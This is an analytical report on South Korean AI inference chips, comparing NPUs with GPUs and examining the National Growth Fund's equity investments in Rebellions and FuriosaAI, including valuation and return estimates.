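A GPU runs every kind of operation on the same general-purpose cores. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) at Hanyang University in Seoul explain in *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* that one part of a core often has to wait while another multiplies matrices, the main calculation in a neural network. An NPU has separate engines for matrix multiplication and for simpler operations, so it can do both at once. The researchers ran a matrix multiplication followed by a simpler operation on both types of chip. The second operation added almost no time on NPUs but a clearly noticeable amount on GPUs.

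Many NPUs also multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of small calculating units. The weights stay in the grid while data flow past them, so the chip reads from memory less often. Park and colleagues say this relieves the memory bottleneck in decoding, but it can reduce reads of the weights only if several tokens need the same ones. For a single user, an NPU that reads its weights from memory at 4.8 terabytes a second has the same limit as the GPU, 69 tokens a second. The NPU can still be the better product if it costs less or uses less power at that speed, which is roughly what the Korean government hopes for.

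The other way past the limit is to use a different kind of memory. GPUs store the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The American company Groq used only static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the processor itself and is much faster but takes up a lot of space. The Groq chip that Golden and colleagues studied can read 80 terabytes a second but holds only 0.23 gigabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 of them.

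An NPU is more efficient than a GPU but less flexible. According to Park and colleagues, NPUs need a separately compiled program for every input length, so operators prepare programs for a few standard lengths and pad shorter inputs to fit. On a Google chip, an input one token over 4,096 had to use the 8,192-token program, which raised the wait for the first output token from 71 to 171 milliseconds. A GPU can also train models and adapt more easily to new designs, so its owner takes less risk if AI models change.

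### What independent tests found

Golden and colleagues compared Nvidia and AMD GPUs with five specialised accelerators, including chips from the American companies Groq, Google, Cerebras and SambaNova. With a small model and few users, Cerebras took 23 percent as long per token as Nvidia's H100, Groq 30 percent and SambaNova 49 percent. When the researchers modelled performance on a 70-billion-parameter model with very long inputs, Cerebras was best for small batches, but GPUs, Google's chip and SambaNova overtook it as the number of users grew.

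Specialised chips did not always save power. During decoding, Nvidia's GPUs drew about half their rated maximum, while Cerebras's hardware drew its full rated maximum. When idle, the GPUs drew 20 percent of their maximum, SambaNova's hardware 40 percent and Cerebras's 80 percent. An operator has to keep the specialised chips busy to save energy, which may be difficult for a government office whose staff go home in the evening.

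*From LLM to Silicon* (2026) collects published speeds for an 8-billion-parameter model, which also show that a faster system can be less energy-efficient. Cerebras's system generated 1,981 tokens a second for one user, compared with 230 for Nvidia's H200 GPU. But the Cerebras system draws an estimated 15 kilowatts and the GPU 700 watts, so the GPU produced more than twice as many tokens per watt. Batching would change both figures, so they are a poor guide to performance in a busy data centre.

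None of these comparisons included a Korean chip. In March 2025 the government cut 57 percent from the budget of a project to replace Nvidia GPUs with Korean NPUs because the chips' performance and usefulness were below expectations, Asia Business Daily reported in *Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy*. The chips have improved since then, but buyers have struggled to judge by how much because each supplier chose its own tests.

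To address this, the ministry and the industry launched K-Perf in December 2025 as a common way to measure NPUs on the models and input lengths that customers use. Asia Business Daily's *2026 to Mark Korea's Rise as a Top 3 AI Powerhouse* (2025) describes a council of 12 suppliers and customers and three related organisations, with certification to follow in early 2026. The suppliers help run the scheme, so it is less independent than testing by an outside laboratory. Participants at a February 2026 meeting with public-sector buyers still asked for prior verification and national certification, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Nokwon, CEO of DeepX*.

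### What the five Korean companies make

Rebellions, FuriosaAI and HyperAccel design chips for data centres. SK Telecom uses Rebellions' ATOM-Max for inference, and Rebellions has since developed the larger Rebel100. FuriosaAI began mass production of its RNGD chip in January 2026. HyperAccel is at an earlier stage. It planned to launch its chip, Bertha, in the first half of 2026 and publish K-Perf results afterwards. In June, Asia Business Daily described a project to use Bertha with an AI model that handles complaints from citizens.

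DeepX and Mobilint make chips that run AI inside or close to a device, without sending the data to a distant data centre. DeepX works with Hyundai on robots. Mobilint's projects include call centres and a monitoring service that uses CCTV and drones. Both companies are part of the K-Nvidia project, but their chips hardly compete with Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

The technical case for NPUs is probably stronger in devices. A robot usually serves one user or one camera, so it cannot batch requests to use a GPU efficiently, and it may have to run on a battery. The need for fixed input sizes also matters less if a camera always delivers images of the same size. In *TileFuse* (2026), moving the matrix multiplications from the GPU to the NPU cut the energy used to process a 4,096-token prompt by 65 percent on one AMD laptop processor and 53 percent on another. The test covered only prefill, where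 memory is less of a constraint, but the energy figures came from measured current rather than a manufacturer's rating.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

A cheaper chip can still take a lot of engineering work to adopt. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and it includes a large library of routines that engineers have tuned over many years. Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They use frameworks such as PyTorch, which call those routines for them. A rival chip maker has to supply its own versions of the routines. Golden and colleagues counted more than 3,000 PyTorch operations, of which SambaNova and Groq supported only a few hundred. They spent about a year and a half trying to run a Llama model on nine Groq racks, and the only versions that worked were ones Groq's engineers had compiled by hand.

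Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes a similar experience with 16 Ascend NPUs from the Chinese company Huawei. To run two versions of a large DeepSeek model, one for grading other models' answers and one for medical images, Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's inference software. Yu also had to switch off several features meant to increase speed, because they gave wrong results or crashed, and to restart the system after recurring hardware faults. Once it worked, the image model matched or exceeded its reference scores.

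This was one deployment of two unusually demanding models, without a parallel test on GPUs. But Yu considers Huawei's software among the most mature alternatives to CUDA, and Huawei is much larger than the Korean designers, one of which, Rebellions, had about 300 employees in April 2026. A Korean company can limit the problem by supporting a few popular models very well, though customers who want to try something new will then prefer a GPU.

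Coding agents may lower this barrier, because they can now write and optimise the low-level routines that a new chip needs. *CANN Bench* (2026), from Huawei researchers, measures how well they do this for Huawei's Ascend chips. Smaller chip makers should benefit most, since they have the fewest engineers and the most missing routines. They would still have to persuade customers to test the resulting software and retrain staff who have used Nvidia's tools throughout their careers.

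### Memory, manufacturing and networks

South Korea's strength in memory chips gives its NPU designers only limited help, because Nvidia also buys HBM from Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, and supply is tight. Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM, for a given capacity or speed, rose by 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary memory fell. A small designer has to order early and pay before it has sold anything. Rebellions' finance chief told Asia Business Daily in April 2026 that more capital let the company buy HBM in advance, and that manufacturing and the masks used to print a chip's circuits were very expensive.

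Each new generation of chips needs more of this money. Samsung's foundry makes Rebellions' chips with its 5- and 4-nanometre processes, and FuriosaAI plans a successor to RNGD with a 2-nanometre process and the newest HBM, according to Digital Today. The National Growth Fund can help with these costs, but it is less certain to fix the shortage of design experience. Samil PwC's *K-팹리스일병구하기* (2025) puts South Korea's share of the world's fabless industry at about 1 percent.

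Large models also need several chips, which must exchange data for every token. Golden and colleagues calculated that a 70-billion-parameter model needs between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the type of chip. Groq's chip was among the best for decoding when they assumed that communication took no time, but not when they included realistic delays. Ma and Patterson explain that decoding involves many small messages, so the delay before each one arrives matters more than how much data the network can carry. A Korean designer therefore has to offer both a good chip and a good network, whereas Nvidia already sells complete racks.

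### Nvidia's own inference chip

Nvidia has reached much the same conclusion about decoding as the Korean government. In December 2025 it agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its founder in a $20 billion deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts the Groq 3 language processing unit* (2026). That is about three times the 10 trillion won that South Korea planned to invest in its whole AI and semiconductor sector in 2026. On 16 March 2026, the day before the meeting in Seoul, NVIDIA (2026) announced a rack of inference chips called Groq 3 LPX.

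Each Groq 3 chip holds 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads 150 terabytes a second, against 22 terabytes for Nvidia's newest GPU, according to Noqta (2026). The 70-gigabyte model would need at least 140 chips, and a rack holds 256. In August, Nvidia said the racks were in full production and cited a test in which they generated 3,400 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model. CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026) reports that this was four times as fast as competing systems.

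The product supports the technical argument for specialised chips but weakens the commercial one. Nvidia's customers can now add such chips to their GPUs without changing supplier. The GPUs process the prompt and share the decoding with the specialised chips, so customers keep most of their flexibility. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said he would give Groq chips about a quarter of the data-centre space for coding applications and GPUs the rest, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026). Samsung manufactures the Groq chip, according to the same report, so South Korea earns money from Nvidia's inference business whether or not its own designers succeed.

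Nvidia is aiming these racks at customers who will pay extra for speed, such as companies whose AI agents write software. The Korean ministry's short-term target is low-cost, low-power inference, where a small designer may find it easier to compete. The ministry has also sought partners to reduce dependence on one supplier. In July 2026 it signed a partnership with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, to develop open systems that combine different makers' chips. FuriosaAI and AMD took part in a follow-up meeting in August on how to include Korean NPUs in such systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Partners with AMD to Build AI Computing Ecosystem*. When AMD announced the partnership, the company and the ministry had not yet decided what the individual programmes would cover or where they would operate.

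## Rebellions: the fund's first purchase of shares

On 26 March 2026, nine days after the meeting in Seoul, the fund's committee approved an investment of 250 billion won (about $166 million) in Rebellions, one of the five chip designers at the meeting. Rebellions designs NPUs for data centres. This was the fund's first direct investment and its first decision under the K-Nvidia project. The fund's three earlier megaproject approvals were for an offshore wind farm, a battery-materials plant and Samsung's chip plant in Pyeongtaek.

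Rebellions is to use the money to mass-produce its newest chip, the Rebel100, and develop its successors. An FSC official said buying equity would help share a young company's technical risks, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Makes Direct Investment of 250 Billion Won*.

### Why reports give both 600 and 640 billion won

The round totaled 600 billion won when the committee approved the deal. Digital Today reported that the fund supplied 250 billion, KDB added 50 billion of its own, and private investors including the financial group Mirae Asset supplied 300 billion. Five days later Rebellions announced a round of 640 billion won (about $424 million). The extra 40 billion came from existing shareholders who used their pre-emptive rights, which let them buy enough new shares to keep their percentage of the company, according to Wowtale's *Rebellions Raises $424M in Pre-IPO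 Round as First Direct Investment*.

Reports also differ on how much Mirae Asset invested. Some say the group invested the full 300 billion won, but Asia Business Daily's *Mirae Asset Venture Investment Leads Rebellions' 640 Billion Won Pre-IPO Round* says it committed 120 billion itself. *리벨리온, 6400억 투자 유치...기업가치 3.4조* (전, 2026) reports that the company's announcement described Mirae as "leading" an investment of 300 billion. Most likely, Mirae paid 120 billion and other investors paid the remaining 180 billion.

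### What the state owns and what it needs to earn

The investors valued Rebellions at about 2.7 trillion won ($1.8 billion) before the deal. Adding the new money gives 3.34 trillion won, close to the 3.4 trillion won ($2.25 billion) the company announced. The difference is probably due to rounding.

fund's stake ≈ 250 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 7.4 percent

KDB's 50 billion won bought another 1.5 percent, so the state supplied 47 percent of the round and acquired roughly 9 percent of the company. KDB may also hold shares from earlier rounds, which would make the state's total stake larger.

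The fund bought redeemable convertible preferred shares. Like the shares it later agreed to buy in Wonik Robotics, these shares can become ordinary shares if the company does well. They also give the fund the right to ask for its money back under certain conditions, though a failed company would probably be unable to pay.

To earn 10 percent a year for five years, the fund's 250 billion won would have to grow by a factor of 1.1⁵, or 1.61, to 403 billion. If the fund's stake stayed the same, Rebellions would then have to be worth 5.5 trillion won. A company usually issues new shares when it lists on the stock market, which reduces existing shareholders' stakes. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that new shares make up a fifth of the company after the listing.

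| Annual return over five years | Value of the fund's stake (billion won) | Company value without new shares (trillion won) | Company value with new shares (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 290 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 percent | 319 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 percent | 403 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 20 percent | 622 | 8.5 | 10.6 |

In March, Asia Business Daily reported that Rebellions was expected to be worth around 5 trillion won at its listing. If it reached that value with newly issued shares making up a fifth of the total, and was still worth the same in 2031, the fund would earn only about 3 percent a year, which would do little more than cover the government's borrowing costs. The fund would earn far more per year by selling soon after a listing in 2027, but a quick sale would be hard to reconcile with Lee Eog-weon's promise of patient capital.

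### A company that spends far more than it earns

Park Sung-hyun, an engineer who had worked at Intel, SpaceX and Morgan Stanley, founded Rebellions in 2020 with several partners, including Oh Jin-wook, who had designed AI chips at IBM. In 2024 the company merged with Sapeon, a chip designer from the SK group, and Samsung invested a year later. It is unusual for Samsung and SK to support the same firm, since their chip businesses are fierce rivals, as Gordon (2026) describes in *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government*.

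Before the National Growth Fund invested, Rebellions had raised 92 billion, 185 billion and 350 billion won in three main rounds, or 627 billion in total. The 2026 round raised slightly more than that total. Other shareholders include the Korean telecom company KT, the British chip designer Arm and the American chip company Marvell.

The company's accounts show why it needed so much. The figures below come from NewsTomato's *[IB토마토]SK텔레콤, AI 반도체 승부수에 지분법 손실 2.6배* (2026).

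| Billion won | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.3 | 32.0 |
| Research and development | 81.7 | 119.8 |
| Operating loss | 87.2 | 120.5 |

Rebellions' revenue grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025, a figure the company often cites, but it started from only about 3 billion won, and the merger may account for part of the growth. The 2026 valuation is more than 100 times the 2025 revenue (about $22 million), so investors are paying almost entirely for future chip sales.

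The net loss for 2025 was much larger, at 206.9 billion won, but this overstates the problem because 69.9 billion won of it involved no cash. That part came from accounting rules Rebellions adopted to prepare for its listing, which treat investors' right to convert preferred shares as a debt that grows when the company becomes more valuable. The fund has now bought shares of the same type, so a successful year could again produce a large loss on paper.

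At the 2025 rate of operating losses, 640 billion won would last a little over five years. It will probably run out sooner, because Rebellions plans to more than double its staff of about 300 and has to pay for mass production.

### The Rebel100

Rebellions completed the Rebel100 in August 2025. It consists of several small chips, called chiplets, that work as one inside a single package. Smaller chips are easier to manufacture without defects, and a designer can reuse them in later products. The package also contains HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung's foundry manufactures Rebellions' chips, and the company has memory partnerships with Samsung and SK hynix. One reason the FSC gave for the investment is that the whole process, from design to manufacturing, takes place in South Korea.

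There is much less evidence about the chip's performance than about its parts. In July 2026 Rebellions announced that a server with its NPUs had run an SK Telecom model with 500 billion parameters, according to Edaily's *리벨리온, 국산 NPU로 SKT 500B AI 모델 구동 성공…“AI 인프라 효율성 입증* (2026). This is an achievement because at one byte per parameter the weights alone take up 500 gigabytes, so the server has to split the model across several chips. But the claim that the test proved the server's efficiency comes from the company, and running a large model does not by itself show that the server is faster or cheaper than one with GPUs.

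Park told Gordon that the company claims only one measure for its hardware: "Tokens per second, per dollar, per watt." The measure is sensible, but to support its claim, Rebellions would need an outside laboratory to run the same model on a Rebel100 server and a current GPU server, with many users at once. No such comparison appears to be public.

In November 2026 SK Telecom ordered 40 Rebel100 servers for a sum in the high 20 billions of won, or about $21 million, according to industry estimates that 전 (2026) reports in *[단독] 국산 NPU 상용 시대 열었다...리벨리온, SKT에 '리벨' 칩 서버 40대 공급*. Each server contains eight accelerator cards, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom deploys 40 servers powered by South Korean AI chips*. If the order cost 27 to 29 billion won, each card cost 84 to 91 million won, including its share of the server. The government paid 112 to 146 million won per GPU in 2025, so a Rebel100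 is some 20 to 40 percent cheaper. Leaving aside electricity and the cost of switching software, it would be the better buy for inference only if it were slower than the GPU by a smaller percentage.

### Customers at home and abroad

SK Telecom is by far Rebellions' most important known customer. By September 2026 four of its commercial services were using Rebellions' chips, which handled about 14 million requests and more than 4 billion tokens a day, according to Wang (2026), in *Rebellions chips process over 4 billion tokens a day for SK Telecom*. That averages about 46,000 tokens a second. In the previous section's example, an H200 GPU running a 70-billion-parameter model generates at most 1,500 tokens a second, so about 30 of them would be needed to match that rate. This comparison is very rough because SK Telecom's services may use smaller models and the daily total may include the tokens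 in users' questions. Still, it suggests a workload for dozens of GPUs, at a time when the government and Korean companies were planning to buy 260,000.

The November order is an advance because it brings the newer chip into regular service. SK Telecom planned to use 70 to 80 percent of the 40 servers for commercial products such as its assistant A. (pronounced "A-dot") and the rest for internal projects. The order is worth nearly as much as Rebellions' 2025 revenue. Telecompaper reports that the servers are now in place and will also run internal tools for tax, accounting and security.

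The order is weaker evidence of demand than its size suggests, because SK Telecom owns part of Rebellions. In the first quarter of 2026, SK Telecom had to record 16.4 billion won of Rebellions' losses in its accounts, 2.6 times as much as a year earlier. It therefore has a reason to help Rebellions that an ordinary customer would not. People in the chip industry also told 전 that government policy had influenced the purchase.

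In August the science ministry also designated products from Rebellions and DeepX as innovative, which allows public institutions to buy them without an open tender (전, 2026, *'국산 AI 반도체' 리벨리온-딥엑스, 공공기관 수의계약·조달 채널 확보*). This gives Rebellions a chance to prove itself, but sales without competition are weak evidence that its chips could win against GPUs.

A Japanese customer may provide a better test. In September Rebellions agreed to supply its RebelRack systems to ai&, a company that sells inference from data centres in Japan. *리벨리온, 日 ai&와 맞손…도쿄 데이터센터에 '리벨랙' 100대 이상 공급 추진* (권, 2026) reports that ai& will start with a first batch in Tokyo and plans to expand to more than 100 systems. It will use them alongside GPUs and expects to run them from the day they arrive, because both companies support the same open-source software. If ai& buys more after using the first batch, that will be a sign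 that the chips save money. Rebellions is also seeking customers in the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia.

### Joining Nvidia's platform

In November, Rebellions, the company at the centre of the K-Nvidia project, agreed to work with Nvidia. It plans to use NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting other companies' processors to Nvidia systems, in its next NPU, the R200. Rebellions will also adopt Nvidia's rack design, and SK Telecom plans to install the finished systems, Nvidia announced. The science ministry supports the project. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026), so it is closer to a statement of intent than an order.

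This is probably a good deal for Rebellions. The company doesn't have to build its own network and rack, and customers who already own GPUs could add its chips without replacing everything else. It can also sell to data centres where it had little chance of replacing GPUs entirely.

The agreement does less for the government's aim of reducing dependence on Nvidia. A data centre with R200 chips would need fewer Nvidia processors for inference, but it would still rely on Nvidia to connect its chips. Nvidia also sells its own inference chips, the Groq racks, and could favour them when it designs the next version of the platform. The ministry's separate work with AMD on open systems gives Korean designers some protection against this.

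Park has argued that real use matters most. At a debate in parliament in September he asked for opportunities to handle actual traffic over long periods, as 권 (2026) reports in *[사이드B] '엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나…GPU+NPU 협력 주목*. 권 also reports that a foreign takeover might need approval from the trade ministry if Rebellions' technology counts as strategically important. That makes a sale to a company such as Nvidia an uncertain way for the fund to recover its investment.

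### The stock market listing

The fund is more likely to exit through a listing on the Kospi, South Korea's main stock market. In July 2026 Rebellions was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and planned to finish its documents by the end of 2026, with JP Morgan and Samsung Securities managing the sale, according to 황 (2026), in *리벨리온, 내년 상반기 코스피 상장 추진⋯美 ADR도 검토*. The company may also offer its shares in the United States later. ETNews' *[사설] AI반도체 3총사, 늦더라도 크게 가야* (2026), an editorial, welcomed the decision of Korean chip designers to prove their businesses first rather than rush to list.

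The valuation has not visibly changed since March. Gordon still gave it as $2.3 billion in late November, the same as in March. Because the won has strengthened, 3.4 trillion won was worth nearly $2.6 billion by December, so Gordon's figure is probably the March valuation at the March exchange rate. Gordon also describes investors as sceptical of AI shares and mentions a wave of cancelled data-centre listings. Rebellions could therefore sell more chips than it did in March and still list for less than 5 trillion won.

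Rebellions wanted to expand mass production by July 2026. At the end of that month, it was still preparing to ship the Rebel100 chip in the second half of the year, according to *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows* (Wang, 2026). The 40 servers for SK Telecom were due only in December. If Rebellions lists in early 2027, investors will have seen just a few months of sales.

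### Did the state attract private money or replace it?

The government hopes that its investments will persuade private investors to put in more. Rebellions' finance chief, Sung Sung-kyu, believes this happened. Sung told Asia Business Daily that foreign investors take the Korean government's approval as a good sign, and called this a "K-certification effect". This is plausible because a foreign fund may know little about Korean chip designers, and a shareholder with the state's resources makes the company less likely to run out of money before its product is ready.

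Mirae Asset's investments offer some support. The group had invested in all three earlier rounds, but only 27 billion won in total, or about 4 percent of what Rebellions raised. In 2026 it invested 120 billion won, nearly a fifth of the round. However, the listing was also closer by then, so Mirae could expect a shorter wait for its money whether or not the state invested.

Private investors had already backed Rebellions, however. It had raised 627 billion won from investors in several countries before the fund bought any shares. Existing shareholders who used their pre-emptive rights in 2026 had an obvious reason to do so, since they would otherwise have owned a smaller percentage of the company.

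The sizes of the last two rounds are more informative. Investors supplied 350 billion won in the round before the fund arrived, and private investors supplied 340 billion won alongside it. Private investment therefore barely changed when the state joined, so the state's 300 billion won looks mostly like additional money. This evidence is not conclusive, because nobody knows what private investors would have offered in 2026 without the state. They might have paid less for each share, in which case the state's money partly benefited the existing owners, who gave up a smaller stake in the company.

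The state's investment probably replaced some money that Rebellions would have raised on the stock market. Sung said that the company had planned to list right away, and that the investment allowed it to grow first. The delay gives Rebellions time to show that the Rebel100 sells, but taxpayers, instead of stock-market investors, carry part of the risk while that is uncertain.

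## FuriosaAI: a larger stake in a second chip designer

Two months after it backed Rebellions, the fund decided to invest even more in a direct competitor. On 28 May 2026 its investment review committee approved a financing of about 800 billion won (roughly $530 million) for FuriosaAI, which also designs inference chips for data centres. Digital Today reported that the fund would buy 370 billion won of shares and KDB 30 billion, and that the company was still raising the other 400 billion. FuriosaAI completed the round in late October at 820 billion won ($620 million).

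### Who paid for the round

The fund's own share of the 800 billion won investment in FuriosaAI is 370 billion, about one and a half times its 250 billion for Rebellions. Some reports, including The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*, attribute the full 800 billion to the fund. *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* (유, 2026) lists the 800 billion beside the 250 billion for Rebellions, which makes the FuriosaAI investment look more than three times as large.

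The dollar amounts below come from the company's announcement, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D to Meet Surging Enterprise AI Inference*. The won amounts use the exchange rate implied by the round's total.

| Investors | Million dollars | Billion won | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | 280 | 370 | 45 percent |
| Existing shareholders, including KDB | 125 | 165 | 20 percent |
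| Foreign investors | 110 | 145 | 18 percent |
| New Korean investors (the remainder) | 105 | 140 | 17 percent |

The private half of the round included money from the state-owned Export-Import Bank of Korea, one of the new Korean investors. The bank had never before invested directly in a start-up. The fund and KDB together supplied $302 million, or 49 percent of the round, so if the bank put in more than $8 million, state institutions supplied over half. The company did not publish the bank's share, and Peddie (2026), in *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD*, points out that the company did not break down the last $105 million by investor.

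Much of the private interest came before the fund's decision. By 21 April FuriosaAI had found about 400 billion won of demand from investors in Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *300 Billion to Be Injected*. In January the company had sought $300 million to $500 million, according to Verdict. It could probably have closed a smaller round without the state, and the fund's money mainly made the round bigger. Korean investors other than the fund and KDB eventually supplied about 275 billion won, well below the April figure. Either some of them dropped out or the company gave them fewer shares than they wanted.

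The round valued FuriosaAI at about $2.9 billion, or 3.8 trillion won, including the new money.

fund's stake ≈ 370 ÷ 3,840 ≈ 9.6 percent

The fund's stake in FuriosaAI is larger than the 7.4 percent it bought in Rebellions. Dina (2026), in *FuriosaAI Series D*, reports that FuriosaAI's valuation quadrupled from $735 million in July 2025. Part of the increase is the new cash. Without it, the company was valued at about $2.3 billion, roughly triple its valuation fifteen months earlier. For the fund to earn 10 percent a year for five years, FuriosaAI would have to be worth 7.7 trillion won, assuming new shares again made up a fifth of the company after a listing.

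### The company that refused Meta

June Paik, an engineer who had worked at AMD and Samsung Electronics, founded FuriosaAI in 2017. Paik kept costs down by perfecting designs on paper until the company could afford to make a chip. DigiTimes reports that the first chip, released in 2021, had a budget of only $6 million. Its results in standard tests helped the company raise $60 million, which paid for developing a much larger chip called RNGD (pronounced "renegade").

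In early 2025, Meta reportedly offered $800 million (about 1.2 trillion won) for FuriosaAI, but the company refused. According to Korean media reports cited by Samaa TV, the two sides disagreed about strategy and organisation after a takeover, not about the price. That July, investors valued FuriosaAI at less than Meta had offered. The 2026 round valued the existing shares at nearly three times the offer, although their owners will not have that money until they can sell.

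The refusal also made FuriosaAI a political favourite. Lee Jae Myung visited its offices in April 2025 while running for president. Lee Eog-weon, chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC), toured the headquarters on 12 May 2026, sixteen days before the committee met (FSC, *FSC Chairman visits Furiosa AI headquarters*, 2026). There is no sign that the visits influenced the committee, but they would have made a rejection awkward.

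### What LG tested

FuriosaAI's first major customer was LG, whose research arm, LG AI Research, develops the EXAONE language models. LG AI Research tested the RNGD chip for about eight months on versions of EXAONE 3.5 with 7.8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In July 2025 the companies announced that the chip had met LG's requirements and delivered 2.25 times the performance per watt of a GPU system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG EXAONE Adopts FuriosaAI Chip, Signals Shift from GPU*. Converge Digest reported that a server with four RNGD cards generated 60 tokens a second with the larger model, or 50 when the model could take in much longer texts.

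The early announcements did not name the GPU. FuriosaAI's product page, *Furiosa RNGD PCIe Card*, identifies it as Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020. A new chip should be more efficient than a five-year-old one, so the result is weak evidence of how RNGD compares with the GPUs a customer could buy in 2025.

LG's later use of RNGD is better evidence. LG was not yet using the chip in regular service at the time of the announcement, but its IT subsidiary, LG CNS, has since adopted it for a cloud platform that automates office tasks, and LG has tested five EXAONE models on the chip. SK Telecom owns part of Rebellions, but LG is not among the investors FuriosaAI named in October, so LG had less reason than SK Telecom to buy chips as a favour.

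### How RNGD works

Neural networks store data in tensors, arrays of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. GPUs usually split a tensor calculation into many two-dimensional matrix multiplications of a fixed size. Peddie explains that RNGD instead treats the whole higher-dimensional operation, called a tensor contraction, as its basic unit of work. A compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, plans every step in advance. FuriosaAI says this design uses less energy because it moves less data around the chip.

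TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes RNGD with a 5-nanometre process. Each card has 48 gigabytes of HBM3 memory with a bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes a second, and draws up to 180 watts, low enough for ordinary air cooling. FuriosaAI gave the power as 150 watts when it introduced the chip in August 2024, according to Converge Digest's *FuriosaAI Reveals High-Efficiency RNGD Chip for AI Inference* (2024).

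RNGD's memory is slow for a data-centre chip, less than a third as fast as that of Nvidia's H200. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example would need two RNGD cards, which could together generate at most 43 tokens a second for one user (3,000 ÷ 70), compared with 69 on one H200. The two cards are rated at 360 watts combined and the H200 at 700, so RNGD would produce about a fifth more tokens per watt. That lead is uncertain, because Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia's GPUs draw only about half their rated power during decoding.

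### How fast and efficient it is

FuriosaAI prefers to compare RNGD with the RTX PRO 6000, a current Nvidia card that is cheaper than the H200 and similar chips. FuriosaAI was involved in every published comparison below.

| Tester | Workload | GPU | Result for RNGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research with FuriosaAI, 2025 | EXAONE 3.5, 7.8 and 32 billion parameters | A100 | 2.25 times the performance per watt |
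| FuriosaAI, April 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 20 to 40 tokens a second for each user | RTX PRO 6000 | 1.8 to 2 times as many users per kilowatt |
| FuriosaAI with Lablup, August 2026 | Qwen3-32B, up to 256 requests at once | RTX PRO 6000 | 1.3 to 1.5 times the throughput per watt |

Lablup sells software that runs on RNGD, so it is a partner and not an independent tester. FuriosaAI's *Benchmarking RNGD on Backend.AI* (2026) summarises Lablup's test, in which four RNGD cards reached 95 percent of the speed of four RTX cards at the heaviest load. Each RNGD card is about as fast as an RTX card but uses less power.

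The size of that advantage depends on whether one compares rated power or actual draw. FuriosaAI's *RNGD outperforms RTX Pro 6000 with the latest SDK* (2026) uses the rated power of complete servers, which is 3 kilowatts for eight RNGD cards and 6.6 for eight RTX cards, or 55 percent less for RNGD. In the Lablup test, RNGD drew only 30 to 44 percent less. The Lablup result is the better guide to an electricity bill. Rated power matters more to an operator whose racks have a fixed power limit, because the operator has to plan for the maximum.

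The ratio also depends on the rack's power limit. FuriosaAI assumes 15 kilowatts, which is enough for five RNGD servers or two RTX servers, a ratio of 2.5. At 20 kilowatts, a rack could hold six RNGD servers or three RTX servers, and the ratio would fall to 2.

FuriosaAI's most impressive claims count only the users who receive a minimum speed. The company says that one month of software work raised the number of users a four-card system could serve from 5.8 to 47.5. Yet with 32 users, the system's total output rose by only 47 percent, from about 750 to 1,100 tokens a second, or from 23 to 34 for each user. If the minimum is 30, that increase takes the count from zero to 32. The improvement is real and useful, but the claim of "8.2 times" as many users greatly exaggerates it. A similar threshold probably helps explain why another company post, *RNGD serves up to 7.4× more SLO-compliant users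 than RTX Pro 6000*, gives a much higher figure than the table does.

RNGD could also match the RTX PRO 6000 and still trail Nvidia's best product. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*, an independent test with a 397-billion-parameter model, put the cost per million tokens at $0.19 on the RTX card and $0.02 on Nvidia's GB300 rack system. The gap would probably be smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model, which needs fewer chips working together. RNGD is therefore most likely to make sense for companies that run medium-sized models in existing, air-cooled data centres.

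Price could decide many of those sales. The RTX card cost $13,250 in April 2026, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 96GB RTX PRO 6000 Matches Four RTX 5090s* (2026). FuriosaAI's product page lists no price for RNGD and refers buyers to its sales staff. Based on rated server power, an RNGD card uses 450 watts less than the RTX card. If it ran all year and electricity cost 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would save about $470 a year. Over five years, the savings would be less than a fifth of the RTX card's price. RNGD also has half as much memory as the RTX card. Unless a customer is short of power, FuriosaAI probably has to charge noticeably less than Nvidia.

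### Production, sales and the next chip

Before the round closed, KoreaTechDesk reported that FuriosaAI was making about 1,000 RNGD cards a month and planned to reach 2,000 to 3,000 by the end of the year. In October FuriosaAI still expected to make 20,000 cards in 2026, an average of nearly 1,700 a month, and more than 40,000 in 2027. Dina reports that the company says it has secured the memory and factory capacity for next year's cards, a considerable advantage while HBM is scarce.

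These plans are for production, not sales. Tae Yoon-seon, an analyst at KB Securities, described FuriosaAI's revenue in June as modest and its losses as continuing, according to Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026). If the company sold 40,000 cards at the full price of the RTX PRO 6000, it would take in $530 million a year, and its valuation would be five to six times its revenue. That multiple would be reasonable for a fast-growing chip company, but FuriosaAI would have to sell every card at a price it probably cannot charge.

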